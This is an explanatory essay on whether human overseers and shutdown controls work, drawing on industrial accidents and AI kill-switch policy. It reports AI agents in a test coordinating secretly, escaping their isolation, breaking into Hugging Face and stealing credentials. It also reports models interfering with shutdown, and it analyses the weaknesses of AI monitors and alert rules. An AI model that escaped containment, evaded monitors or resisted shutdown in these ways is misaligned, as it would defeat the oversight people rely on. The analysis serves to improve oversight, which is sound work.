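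| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

If the whole drop came from the three altered cases, the doctors' reasoning scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. A 20-hour course did not fully protect them from bad advice.

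The trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no group of untrained doctors. It also compared bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice misleading the other. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues avoided the second problem in a 2023 trial, one of several that *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews, by also measuring how clinicians did without AI. Their 457 clinicians got 73 percent of diagnoses right unaided. Systematically biased AI advice lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. A visual explanation that should have revealed the bias did little to help, as accuracy still fell by about 9 points.

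Knowing the work may protect people from an AI's mistakes better than a course about AI does. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases with and without an AI model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 12 of those 120, or one in ten, a pathologist did worse by adopting its mistake. Reading tissue is the pathologists' daily work, and they could check the model against what they saw. But the two trials used very different tasks, and nobody planted the pathology model's mistakes to look convincing, so the contrast is only suggestive.

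Researchers have also started testing additions to training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had been trained in AI. They tested a behavioural nudge meant to help the doctors match their scrutiny of the LLM's advice to its accuracy.

### A programme for people who oversee AI agents

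A company that based its overseer training on this evidence would spend little time on lectures about automation bias and much more on practice with failures. It would plant several kinds of failure, since people seem to learn about each kind separately. For example, an agent might propose a harmful command, report a backup that doesn't exist, or do something dangerous that the monitoring software fails to flag.

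The Berlin experiments support this method, but they tested students over a few hours. A much larger workplace trial was discouraging. Grant Ho and colleagues sent fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a California hospital system over eight months and gave randomly chosen employees training when they clicked on one. Trained employees clicked only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Most of them closed the training page within a minute, so the trial may be better evidence about training that people can skip than about planted failures. A company should probably make overseers work through each miss with someone who can explain it.

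Planted failures can also counter the tendency to miss rare targets. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people searching simulated luggage missed fewer rare weapons if they regularly had short bursts of practice in which weapons were common and feedback was immediate. An overseer could start each shift with ten minutes of such practice. Nobody seems to have tried this with people who approve an agent's commands.

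Some drills should come without warning. In 2013 Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies they had all practised, such as a stall. The pilots responded well when the emergency came as it had in training, but much less consistently when it came as a surprise. Varied, unpredictable practice appears to help. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained two groups of ten pilots, one with predictable exercises and the other with unpredictable ones, and the second group coped better with a new and unexpected problem. Hawley reports that the Defense Science Board recommended simulations with "unbriefed surprises" for Patriot crews. He also warns that simulators are weakest at preparing people for the situations that matter most, the extreme ones in which someone will have to step in, because trainers have difficulty inventing them.

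The company should then measure how many planted failures each overseer catches, since completing a course is little evidence of that. The test needs a fair number of failures, because someone who catches 18 out of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. Process engineers usually assume that an operator misses one failure in ten. To be 95 percent confident that an overseer does better than that, the company would have to see them catch 29 in a row. Pooling a whole team's results would give an answer sooner but would hide the weakest members.

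Overseers should requalify whenever the company replaces the model, as well as at regular intervals. Regular retesting has a long record in aviation and nuclear power, but the right interval for overseeing AI agents is unknown. Based on the resuscitation trial, monthly sessions are a reasonable starting guess, and the company could adjust the interval once it sees how fast its own overseers' detection rates fall.

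Each part of this programme has some support from other work, but no published trial has tested the full programme on people who supervise AI agents. Anthropic's study of planted commands measured how many its testers caught, but didn't train the testers. A trial would be fairly cheap. If about 14 percent of untrained people refuse a planted command, as in that study, a trial giving one planted command each to 100 trained and 100 untrained people would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 30 percent among the trained group. A second planted command three months later would show how much of the improvement had lasted.

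## Whether people use the power to stop

Noticing a danger helps little if nobody stops the system. Stopping is often expensive, and the person who orders it may look foolish if nothing was wrong. In several serious incidents, people had a warning and a working switch but waited for more certainty or for someone else's permission.

### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. On the night of July 6, 1988, it exploded and burned, killing 165 of the 226 people aboard and two rescuers.

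A pump failed at 9:45 p.m., and the crew would have to stop the gas compressors unless they got a replacement running. They found a maintenance permit for the spare pump that suggested they could safely restart it, but they did not find a second permit, which recorded that someone had removed the pump's safety valve. When they started the pump, gas leaked out where the valve had been and exploded at about 10 p.m.

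Geoff Bollands, the control-room operator, pressed the emergency stop before he escaped. That shut down Piper Alpha's own production, but pipelines also linked it to two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan:

- Shortly before 10:20: The managers of Claymore and Tartan learn of the explosion and fire. Both keep producing while they wait for orders from shore.
- 10:20: The fire bursts the gas pipeline from Tartan.
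- About 10:30: Tartan shuts its gas pipeline.
- 10:50: A second gas pipeline bursts.
- 11:20: The gas pipeline to Claymore bursts. Claymore's manager has by now received an order to stop and has begun to release the pressure in the line, but has not finished.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, found both managers ill prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own. British law already made each manager responsible for safety on his own platform. But according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, the crews did not feel empowered to stop production without instructions from shore.

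Money also influenced the decision to keep Piper Alpha running. The platform normally shut down for three to six weeks in summer so that crews could test its safety valves. Steve Rae, who survived the fire, told a workshop of the US National Academies that in 1988 demand for oil and the platform's cash flow were too high for its owner, Occidental, to consider a shutdown. The company instead had the valves tested while the platform kept running, which left a pump without its safety valve.

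The managers also didn't know how bad the fire was, because the first explosion had cut Piper Alpha's communications. They treated the lack of news as a reason to wait.

An immediate stop would not have saved the platform. The managers learned of the fire only minutes before the first gas pipeline burst, and nobody could have emptied the gas lines in time. SPE's *Process Safety* attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the amount of gas and oil in the connected pipelines. But shutting the oil lines sooner would probably have helped, because pressure from the other platforms probably pushed oil back towards Piper Alpha and fed the fire that was heating the gas pipes. A rule to stop whenever they lost contact with Piper Alpha would have shut down the other platforms at about 10 p.m., before anyone had to judge how serious the fire was, but it would also have shut them down for every radio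 fault.

### Stop-work authority

Many hazardous industries now give every employee the authority to halt a job that looks dangerous. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* describes this as a power for "any employee at any level". Companies often ask staff to sign a pledge to use it, but many employees still don't stop unsafe work. SHRM's *Stopping Unsafe Work* lists the reasons people give, such as being new to the job or the crew, feeling intimidated, and hearing colleagues say they have always done it this way.

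Some workers fear for their jobs. In a House of Commons debate on the Cullen report (Hansard, 1991), the MP Chris Mullin described a "climate of fear" among offshore contract workers, who believed that asking questions about safety could get them marked "not required back". The energy secretary, John Wakeham, replied that he would not tolerate victimisation and asked for evidence of it.

Some evidence on job security comes from Ontario, where workers have a legal right to refuse unsafe work. In a study of about 300 refusals from 1987 and 1988, reported by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, only 16.2 percent came from workers without a union. If unions covered about a third of the workforce, a unionised worker was roughly ten times as likely to refuse as a non-union worker. Unions may have been more common in dangerous jobs, which would explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

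An employee and a company may disagree about when to stop because they face different losses. Suppose the company loses 1 unit from a needless stop and 1,000 from an accident. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, stopping is worthwhile for the company when 1,000*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 0.1 percent. Suppose the employee expects a reprimand equivalent to losing 1 unit for a needless stop and blame equivalent to losing 9 units for an accident. Stopping is then worthwhile for the employee only when *p* is above 10 percent. When *p* is between 0.1 and 10 percent, the company would want a stop, but the employee has a reason to carry on.

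People are less likely to stop a job when others could also stop it, because each expects a smaller share of the blame for letting it continue. IRMI's *Stop Work Authority and the Bystander Effect* lists this diffusion of responsibility among the obstacles to stop-work policies. On the Navy's carriers, sailors are more willing to halt flight operations because their superiors don't punish them for doing so unnecessarily.

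Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) found in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* that people readily stop work under some conditions. One of the researchers spent three months at a water utility and rode with six crews who repaired leaks and burst pipes. The crews often stopped, usually by handing the job to a crew with better equipment or more time. They found this easy because they saw it as the best way to get the job done, and they didn't think of it as a safety decision.

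Written procedures rarely led crews to stop. A checklist might make a crew consider stopping, but if they couldn't comply with it, the next crew probably couldn't either, so handing the job over seemed pointless. Havinga and colleagues therefore doubt that procedures, assertiveness training and stop-work policies are the best ways to get people to stop. They suggest giving crews other ways to finish the job, which the crews can arrange themselves.

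The study defined a stop broadly, including any job that a crew considered not finishing as planned. Handing over a leaking pipe also costs far less than shutting down an oil platform. The study is good evidence that people stop when stopping is cheap and ordinary, but it doesn't show what they would do when a stop costs millions. Earlier focus groups found more support for formal policies, because workers said it was useful to have a rule to point to.

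### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left each other messages on a shared internal service, got online, and searched for the answers.

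The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that staff had several chances to step in:

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | The information does not reach the leaders who later handle the incident |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run that is using the message board | On-call staff advise that they don't need to stop the run |
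| July 5 | After an outage and a second alert, responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control of the shared service | They take the service offline, fix the flaw they have found and rebuild it |
| July 7 | The known flaw is fixed | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 11–13 | No alert reaches staff | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | A third alert shows unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigate, begin stopping the tests, and connect them to Hugging Face the next day |

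OpenAI could have halted the tests at any point in June. Two groups of employees had seen the message board by June 27, two weeks before the break-in, but the leaders in charge on July 5 didn't know about it or didn't understand what it meant. They fixed one flaw and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

The decision to let the run continue on June 27 was the most important one, because the responders had both an alert and a largely correct explanation of it. Nobody outside the company knows why they made that decision. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the report, criticizes it for including essentially no reasoning from employees. One likely explanation is that signs of hacking looked normal because ExploitGym's tasks involve hacking. The crew at Three Mile Island similarly dismissed a hot pipe because it had been hot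 for some time. Cost may also have played a part, but there is no evidence of that.

After the third alert, people lost time working out what to stop. The alert, which came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, did not identify the tests as the cause. By 2:43 p.m. the agents had read 956 stored passwords and keys, and at 4:48 p.m. they created a new administrator account.

OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company afterwards paused parts of its AI development over safety for the first time. It had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a critical cybersecurity risk, and its own policy required a pause in that case. Executives can evidently order an expensive stop after a public failure, but an on-call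 engineer with an ambiguous alert is in a much weaker position to do so.

### The 30-minute rule

While members of Congress proposed a kill switch law, OpenAI changed its own rules for responding to alerts. AI monitors now read the models' reasoning and actions during training and testing, and the process works like this:

1. When a monitor detects something worrying, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
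2. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment.
3. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. Engineers are building a system that ends a test if the people it pages don't answer within a short time.
5. The eventual aim is a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

The third step requires anyone who wants to continue a run to show that it is safe, whereas on June 27 anyone who wanted to stop the run would have had to argue that it was dangerous. The change matters only when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that after 30 minutes, staff can dismiss 70 of 100 alerts and confirm 5, and that 2 of the 25 uncertain alerts are real. Staff would miss both dangers if they let the uncertain runs continue, but pausing those runs to avoid this would mean pausing 23 needlessly.

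Lord Cullen made a similar change to offshore regulation. After his report, oil companies had to present a safety case, a document showing that they had identified the major hazards on a platform and could control them. Bud's Offshore Energy, an industry blog, criticises an American rule on offshore wells for instead requiring the regulator to prove that an operation is unsafe before refusing it.

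Each step in OpenAI's plan covers a different human failure:

| What the staff do | 30-minute rule | Rule plus automatic ending | Fully autonomous shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly show that the alert is false | Continues | Continues | Stops needlessly |
| Remain unsure | Pauses | Pauses | Stops |
| Don't answer | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Wrongly decide that the alert is false | Continues | Continues | Stops |

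The June 27 decision probably belongs in the last row. The responders traced the alert to an approved test, and a responder today could call such an alert a false positive because its source is known. Whether the rule would have stopped that run depends on what counts as a false positive. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a list would help more than a deadline, because the responders would have had to escalate the message board however harmless it looked.

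OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the calculation after it knew what to look for. The page would also only have given staff another chance to decide whether to stop the agents, like the one they had after the June alert.

Half an hour may also be too long. On July 11, the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers and, 26 minutes later, posted login credentials from it where other agents could use them. The notification and the decision can each take up to 30 minutes, so a pause could come an hour after the monitor detects a problem. The rule is therefore much more useful for responding to early signs, such as the message board, than for stopping an attack in progress.

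The rule also barely covers restarting. The responders intervened on July 5, but two days later the tests were running again with the message board still unexplained. OpenAI says it is clarifying who may approve a restart. If the burden of proof stays on whoever wants to continue, they should have to explain everything unusual that staff found, including anything that did not cause the outage.

### The dead man's handle

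Railways have used stop by default for more than a century, with a pedal or handle that stops the train unless the driver keeps pressing it. This dead man's handle works well because stopping a train is usually safe and a driver who faints will usually release the handle.

On January 31, 2003, the driver of a commuter train near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls. Investigators concluded that the weight of his legs had probably held the deadman pedal in place, so the brakes didn't apply automatically. The train left the track on a curve at about 117 kilometres an hour, nearly twice the limit, and the driver and six passengers died. A guard on the train could have applied the emergency brake but didn't. Investigators thought the guard might have dozed off, and that a culture in which the driver was firmly in charge had made it harder for the guard to act.

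Many railways now add a vigilance device, which sounds an alert every so often and brakes the train unless the driver responds. Tired drivers can learn to press the button almost without thinking, so regular responses don't prove that the driver is paying attention.

OpenAI's planned system for unanswered pages resembles the dead man's handle, since both stop the system when nobody responds. But a driver has to keep responding throughout the journey, while OpenAI's staff have to respond only after an alert. No alert reached them from July 11 to 13, so the planned system would not have stopped anything. A closer copy of the handle would end every high-risk run after, say, four hours unless someone had looked at its records and approved another four. This would take a lot of staff time, and the reviewers might start approving runs as automatically as a tired driver presses the button.

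### When most alerts are false

Staff who see frequent false alerts could learn to clear alerts quickly, which would undermine the 30-minute rule. Even a very accurate monitor will produce mostly false alerts if real dangers are rare. Suppose a company has 100,000 runs a month, of which 5 are dangerous. If its monitor flags 99 percent of dangerous runs and 0.1 percent of harmless ones, it will send about 105 alerts a month, and only about 5 will be real.

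People respond less readily to alarms that are often false. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues gave volunteers alarms of varying reliability while they worked on another task, and most responded about as often as the alarms were true. In a hospital study published in 2015, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues found that nurses took longer to respond to a patient monitor when it had recently produced many alarms that needed no action. OpenAI's staff may behave differently, since they get a page and a deadline rather than constant beeping, but an engineer who has dismissed 20 alerts in a row as false will expect the 21st to be false too.

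A company can reduce the problem by paging people only for the most severe alerts, as OpenAI does. In the example, cutting the monitor's false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent would leave about 15 alerts a month, a third of them real. But a stricter monitor can also miss more real problems. The June 27 alert, which turned out to be one of the most important, might not have counted as severe.

Requiring staff to justify dismissing an alert may also help. OpenAI's rule already requires a conclusive reason, and the company could ask for it in writing and have a second person check a sample. It could also plant test alerts among the real ones and count how many of them staff wrongly dismiss. None of this works if staff can paste in the same sentence each time.

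Making pauses less disruptive would probably do more. If staff can save a test and resume it an hour later with little lost, they have less reason to rush their review of an alert. The water crews stopped readily because another crew could finish the job. Similarly, a company could move a suspicious run to a more isolated system, where it can continue while someone investigates. Pausing a large training run is harder because it ties up many expensive chips while it waits.

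Fully autonomous shutdown removes the person who clears the alerts, so nobody can dismiss a real one. But every false alert then causes a shutdown, and the people whose work it interrupts will want engineers to make the monitor less sensitive. Uber's engineers had their test car wait a second before braking hard because of a similar worry about false alarms. A company that automates its shutdowns should therefore give the final say over the monitor's settings to someone who doesn't lose research time when it shuts the system down.

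## Whether shutdown controls work when they are needed

A fully automatic shutdown depends entirely on the device. Shutdown controls can go wrong in four ways. The device may not work in the emergency or may make it worse, workers may have disabled it, it may stop the system when nothing is wrong, or it may work as designed when stopping is itself dangerous. The probability of failure on demand usually covers only faults in the device, so it can be very low even for a control that won't help.

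### Chernobyl: a shutdown that added power

Early on April 26, 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing a turbine on reactor 4 when they pressed the emergency shutdown button. Within seconds the power surged and the reactor exploded. This account follows INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The button drove control rods down into the core to absorb neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going. Below the absorbing part, each rod had a section of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with about 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out, so for the first few seconds the rod strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. A rod took about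 18 seconds to go in completely.

Normally enough rods were already partly inserted for their absorbers to start working immediately. The plant's rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but the reactor had about eight. Most of the others were fully withdrawn, and they all came down together. In this type of reactor, the reaction also speeds up as the cooling water turns to steam. INSAG-7 doesn't settle what began the surge, but it concludes that the rods probably contributed decisively.

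Engineers had seen the effect in 1983, while starting up a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but had not made them by 1986. The operators' instructions did not explain that the shutdown system needed those 15 rods to work properly. The advisory group's first report, in 1986, put most of the blame on the operators, but INSAG-7 moved much of it to the design.

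The operators had still broken the rule, so better training might have prevented the accident. But before anyone could train them to keep the button safe to press, someone would have had to admit that pressing it could be dangerous.

An operator with a separate switch can sometimes make up for a failed automatic shutdown. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days because two breakers, each a backup for the other, had both stuck after poor maintenance. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. Their switch worked because it also powered a second coil in the breakers that the automatic signal did not use.

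### Deepwater Horizon: a blowout preventer that did not seal

Offshore drillers rely on a blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that can close off a well. Its last resort is the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut through the drill pipe and seal the hole. On the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, the crew could trigger the ram, and an automatic "deadman" system would trigger it if the preventer lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig.

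On April 20, 2010, gas from the well reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people. The crew pressed the emergency disconnect button minutes later, but nothing happened, probably because the explosions had cut the cables. The deadman system had two control units, either of which could fire the ram. In its 2014 report, the CSB found that both had wiring faults. In one unit, the fault had drained a battery. The other probably worked that night, but only because one of its batteries had also run down, which happened to cancel the effect of the bad wiring.

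By then, pressure in the well had buckled the drill pipe and pushed part of it out of the blades' reach, so the blades punctured the pipe without sealing the well. Investigators working for the government thought the ram closed two days later, but they also blamed the off-centre pipe. Oil flowed for 87 days.

Other blowout preventers had a poor record too. A 2009 study by the Norwegian company Det Norske Veritas found 11 cases in which deepwater crews lost control of a well and used the preventer. It failed in five of them. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be between about 17 and 77 percent, but even the low end is higher than the 10 percent failure rate that process engineers usually assume for an operator.

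Regular testing can miss a problem like this, even though it is a large part of the case for devices. A driller can close the ram every few weeks in a quiet well with a straight pipe and learn nothing about whether it would work on a buckled one. Similarly, an AI company that tests its off switch on a cooperative model learns little about whether the switch would work on a model that resists.

### Guards that workers bypass

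A working device can also be switched off. In 2006, Germany's federation of accident insurers published a survey of safety professionals on metalworking machines. The respondents estimated that workers had bypassed about 37 percent of protective devices, permanently or from time to time, and that this caused a quarter of machine accidents. These figures are estimates by people who visit factories, not counts, but they are too high to be explained by a few reckless workers.

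Suppose an interlock fails once in a hundred demands, and workers bypass it 5 percent of the time. Its overall probability of failure is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.06. About six times as many accidents get through as if workers never bypassed it, and a more reliable interlock would hardly help, because bypassing causes most of the failures.

Workers usually bypass a guard because it gets in the way of the job. They can't clear a jam with the door shut or watch a tool cut with the machine stopped. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, calls for designers to list each task and work out whether a worker can do it with the guard working and what they would gain by defeating the guard. If they would gain something, the designer should first remove the reason to defeat it, for example by adding a mode in which the machine runs slowly while the worker holds down a button,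 and only then consider sensors that are harder to fool.

False alarms are another common reason. Deepwater Horizon's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that managers had set the rig's general alarm not to sound automatically, because they didn't want false alarms waking the crew at night.

### Needless stops and sensor voting

A spurious trip, in which a safety system shuts down a plant unnecessarily, can be expensive. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sits idle for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth about $1 million at $40 per megawatt-hour. Restarting a plant can also be more dangerous than leaving it running. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened while workers were restarting a unit after maintenance.

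Engineers reduce spurious trips by having several sensors vote. With one-of-two voting, the system stops if either sensor reports danger. With two-of-three, it stops if any two agree. Suppose each sensor has a probability *p* = 0.01 of missing a real danger and gives a false alarm *s* = 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. Technicians take a week, τ, to repair a sensor that is giving a false alarm. If the sensors fail independently:

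| Voting | Chance of missing a danger | Spurious trips a year | One spurious trip every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | *p* = 0.01 | *s* = 0.05 | 20 years |
| One of two | *p*² = 0.0001 | 2*s* = 0.1 | 10 years |
| Two of two | about 2*p* = 0.02 | 2*s*²τ = 0.0001 | about 10,000 years |
| Two of three | about 3*p*² = 0.0003 | 6*s*²τ = 0.0003 | about 3,500 years |

One-of-two voting misses the fewest dangers but doubles the spurious trips. Two-of-three voting needs one more sensor and misses three times as many dangers as one-of-two, but it nearly eliminates spurious trips, so designers often choose it where stopping is expensive.

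These figures don't account for faults that the sensors share. If 5 percent of each sensor's failures affect all the sensors at once, one-of-two misses a danger about 6 times in 10,000 and two-of-three about 8 times, so their miss rates are much closer. Two-of-three would also have a spurious trip about every 400 years instead of every 3,500.

AI monitors seem to share faults to a much greater degree. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports on a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. If each run had an independent 50 percent chance of missing an attack, all ten would miss it only about once in 1,000 attacks. Ten copies of the monitor voting together would still have missed at least 20 attacks. The figures come from a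 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer Anthropic's latest model.

### When stopping is dangerous

Shutting down an engine that could safely be stopped on a factory floor can be fatal in flight. On February 4, 2015, a TransAsia ATR 72 was climbing out of Taipei when a faulty connection caused an automatic device to disable the right engine's propeller, although the engine was sound. Taiwan's accident investigators found that the captain then shut down the left engine, which was also working, instead of the right one. The plane crashed into a river, killing 43 of the 58 people aboard.

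Reactors are a different problem, since an operator can stop the chain reaction but not all of the heat. Radioactive material in the fuel goes on decaying. A standard approximation for the heat that remains is

*P* / *P*₀ = 0.066 × (*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2))

*P*₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown, and *T* is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. After a year of running, about 1.1 percent of the power remains an hour after shutdown, and about 0.5 percent after a day. The larger reactors that melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011 each produced 2,381 megawatts of heat at full power. A day after shutdown, each would still have produced about 11 megawatts, enough to boil away about 15 tonnes of water an hour.

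When the earthquake struck on March 11, all three of the plant's running reactors tripped as designed, a complete success by the usual measure. But the tsunami came about 50 minutes later and knocked out most of the power for cooling, and all three cores melted over the next few days.

Before designing a shutdown control, designers need to know what state the system will be in after shutdown and what has to keep running to hold it there.

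### How far to shut an AI system down

An AI system has no single off switch. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, written with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe shutdown at several levels, from the software that lets a model act to the chips it runs on. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with technical control of the switch, which may not be the company that built the model. Each also allows both narrow and wide stops. For an ordinary commercial model, the arrangement might look like this:

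| Level | Narrow stop | Wide stop | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | One request or session | Every agent on a company's account | Company using the agent |
| Access to the model | One user's account | All users | AI company, or a cloud company that hosts the model |
| Network | One internet address | Connections between many addresses | Network operator |
| Hardware | One chip | A whole data centre | Data-centre operator |

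Wider stops do more damage because other people share the same equipment. Shutting off a data centre to stop one agent also shuts off whatever else runs there, which may include a bank's payments or a hospital's records. The shutdown may also fail to stop the agent. A-Team Insight, a trade site, points out that a domestic order may reach only one part of a system whose model and backups are in other countries.

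A narrow stop is less disruptive but more likely to miss something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocking one account causes 1 unit of loss and ends an incident 70 percent of the time, while shutting the data centre causes 200 units and ends it 95 percent of the time. Trying the account first and shutting the data centre only if that fails causes an average loss of 1 + 0.3 × 200, or 61 units. Shutting the data centre first is better only if the agent would do more than about 460 units of damage before staff notice that blocking the account has failed. A company that can check quickly whether a stop has worked can therefore try the narrow one first.

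Feldgoise and colleagues add that the right switch depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking their account or address may be enough. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several organisations may have to act together. Whoever gives the order has to know where the incident is coming from, which stop would end it with the least disruption, who controls that stop, and how to confirm that it worked. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff lost hours trying to work out where the incident was coming from.

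Companies already sell targeted shutdown controls. MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, has a product that can halt one request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and block the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* explains that such a switch sits outside the model's reasoning, so the agent can't ignore or disable it. The Therac-25 showed the need for this separation, because its safety checks ran on the same software that failed. The separation matters more for AI, because in some controlled tests models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. TechTarget also warns that these switches can interrupt legitimate work, which gives users a reason to turn them off. Many Claude Code users had already bypassed its permission checks for much the same reason as the metalworkers.

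The other extreme is to build the switch into the chips themselves. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop by default without it. If each message had a one-in-a-million chance of getting lost, a chip would stop needlessly about once every two years. Requiring three missed messages in a row would almost eliminate these stops and delay an intended one by two minutes. But if the authorities' own transmitter broke down, every chip would still stop at once.

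*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips as possible controls at data centres. Castro (2024) objected in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* that kill switches would raise costs for American chipmakers and make customers worry about the US government shutting down their computing unilaterally.

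That worry looked more reasonable after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the order covered only foreign nationals' access, but became in effect a global shutdown because Anthropic had no way to verify nationality at that scale. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article for NEPIC, an industry group in north-east England, reports that British users lost access without warning.

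Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this was a spurious trip. The government said a trusted partner had shown that users could bypass the safeguards and build a cyberweapon. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow, already known to regulators, and present in competing models. Small Wars Journal notes that no independent technical standard existed for deciding between the two accounts. Either way, the shutdown was much wider than the order's stated target, because nobody had built a narrower one.

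### Objections to a government kill switch

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off, and when that would be justified. The June order shows that these questions matter in practice, because it shut off something other than what officials had named. The federal bill specifies who would give the order, but one of the incidents that would justify it, a system pursuing a goal that nobody intended, could be anything from a catastrophe to an ordinary bug.

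Mark Nitzberg says in Hall's article that officials may also have to decide before they have all the information. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, thinks a local switch is technically trivial, since someone can unplug a cable, but a global one is almost impossible. He also doubts that companies would use even a simple switch, because they would lose customers and ground to competitors.

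In Britain, the argument has been about whether a national switch is worth having. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that run in them. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would require a minister to have reasonable grounds to believe that an important network has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result could be catastrophic.

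The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and in some cases a company could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or order compensation. Data-centre operators would have to hold regular emergency exercises, which the American bill does not require. They would also have to review what went wrong before restarting. Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs supported the amendment. The campaign group ControlAI worked on the amendment with Sobel, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

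When MPs debated the bill on June 16, 2026, Sobel argued that having data centres in Britain lets the government regulate them, and that Greater London is Europe's largest market for them (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords were also calling for emergency powers by September.

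The British government rejected a kill switch for dangerous AI on September 11. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models there would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC's report, adds that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought a British switch would give little protection against superintelligent systems built in America. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (Lloyd, 2026) describes the proposal as a "last-resort power". *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued more broadly against a British AI law. He told the BBC that no one country could pass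 such a law and that Britain might lose access to the newest models if it tried.

Supporters of shutdown controls reply that having none would be worse. ControlAI argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a regulator who learned of an emergency today would have no quick way to stop several companies at once. Even another AI developer who noticed the danger might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them.

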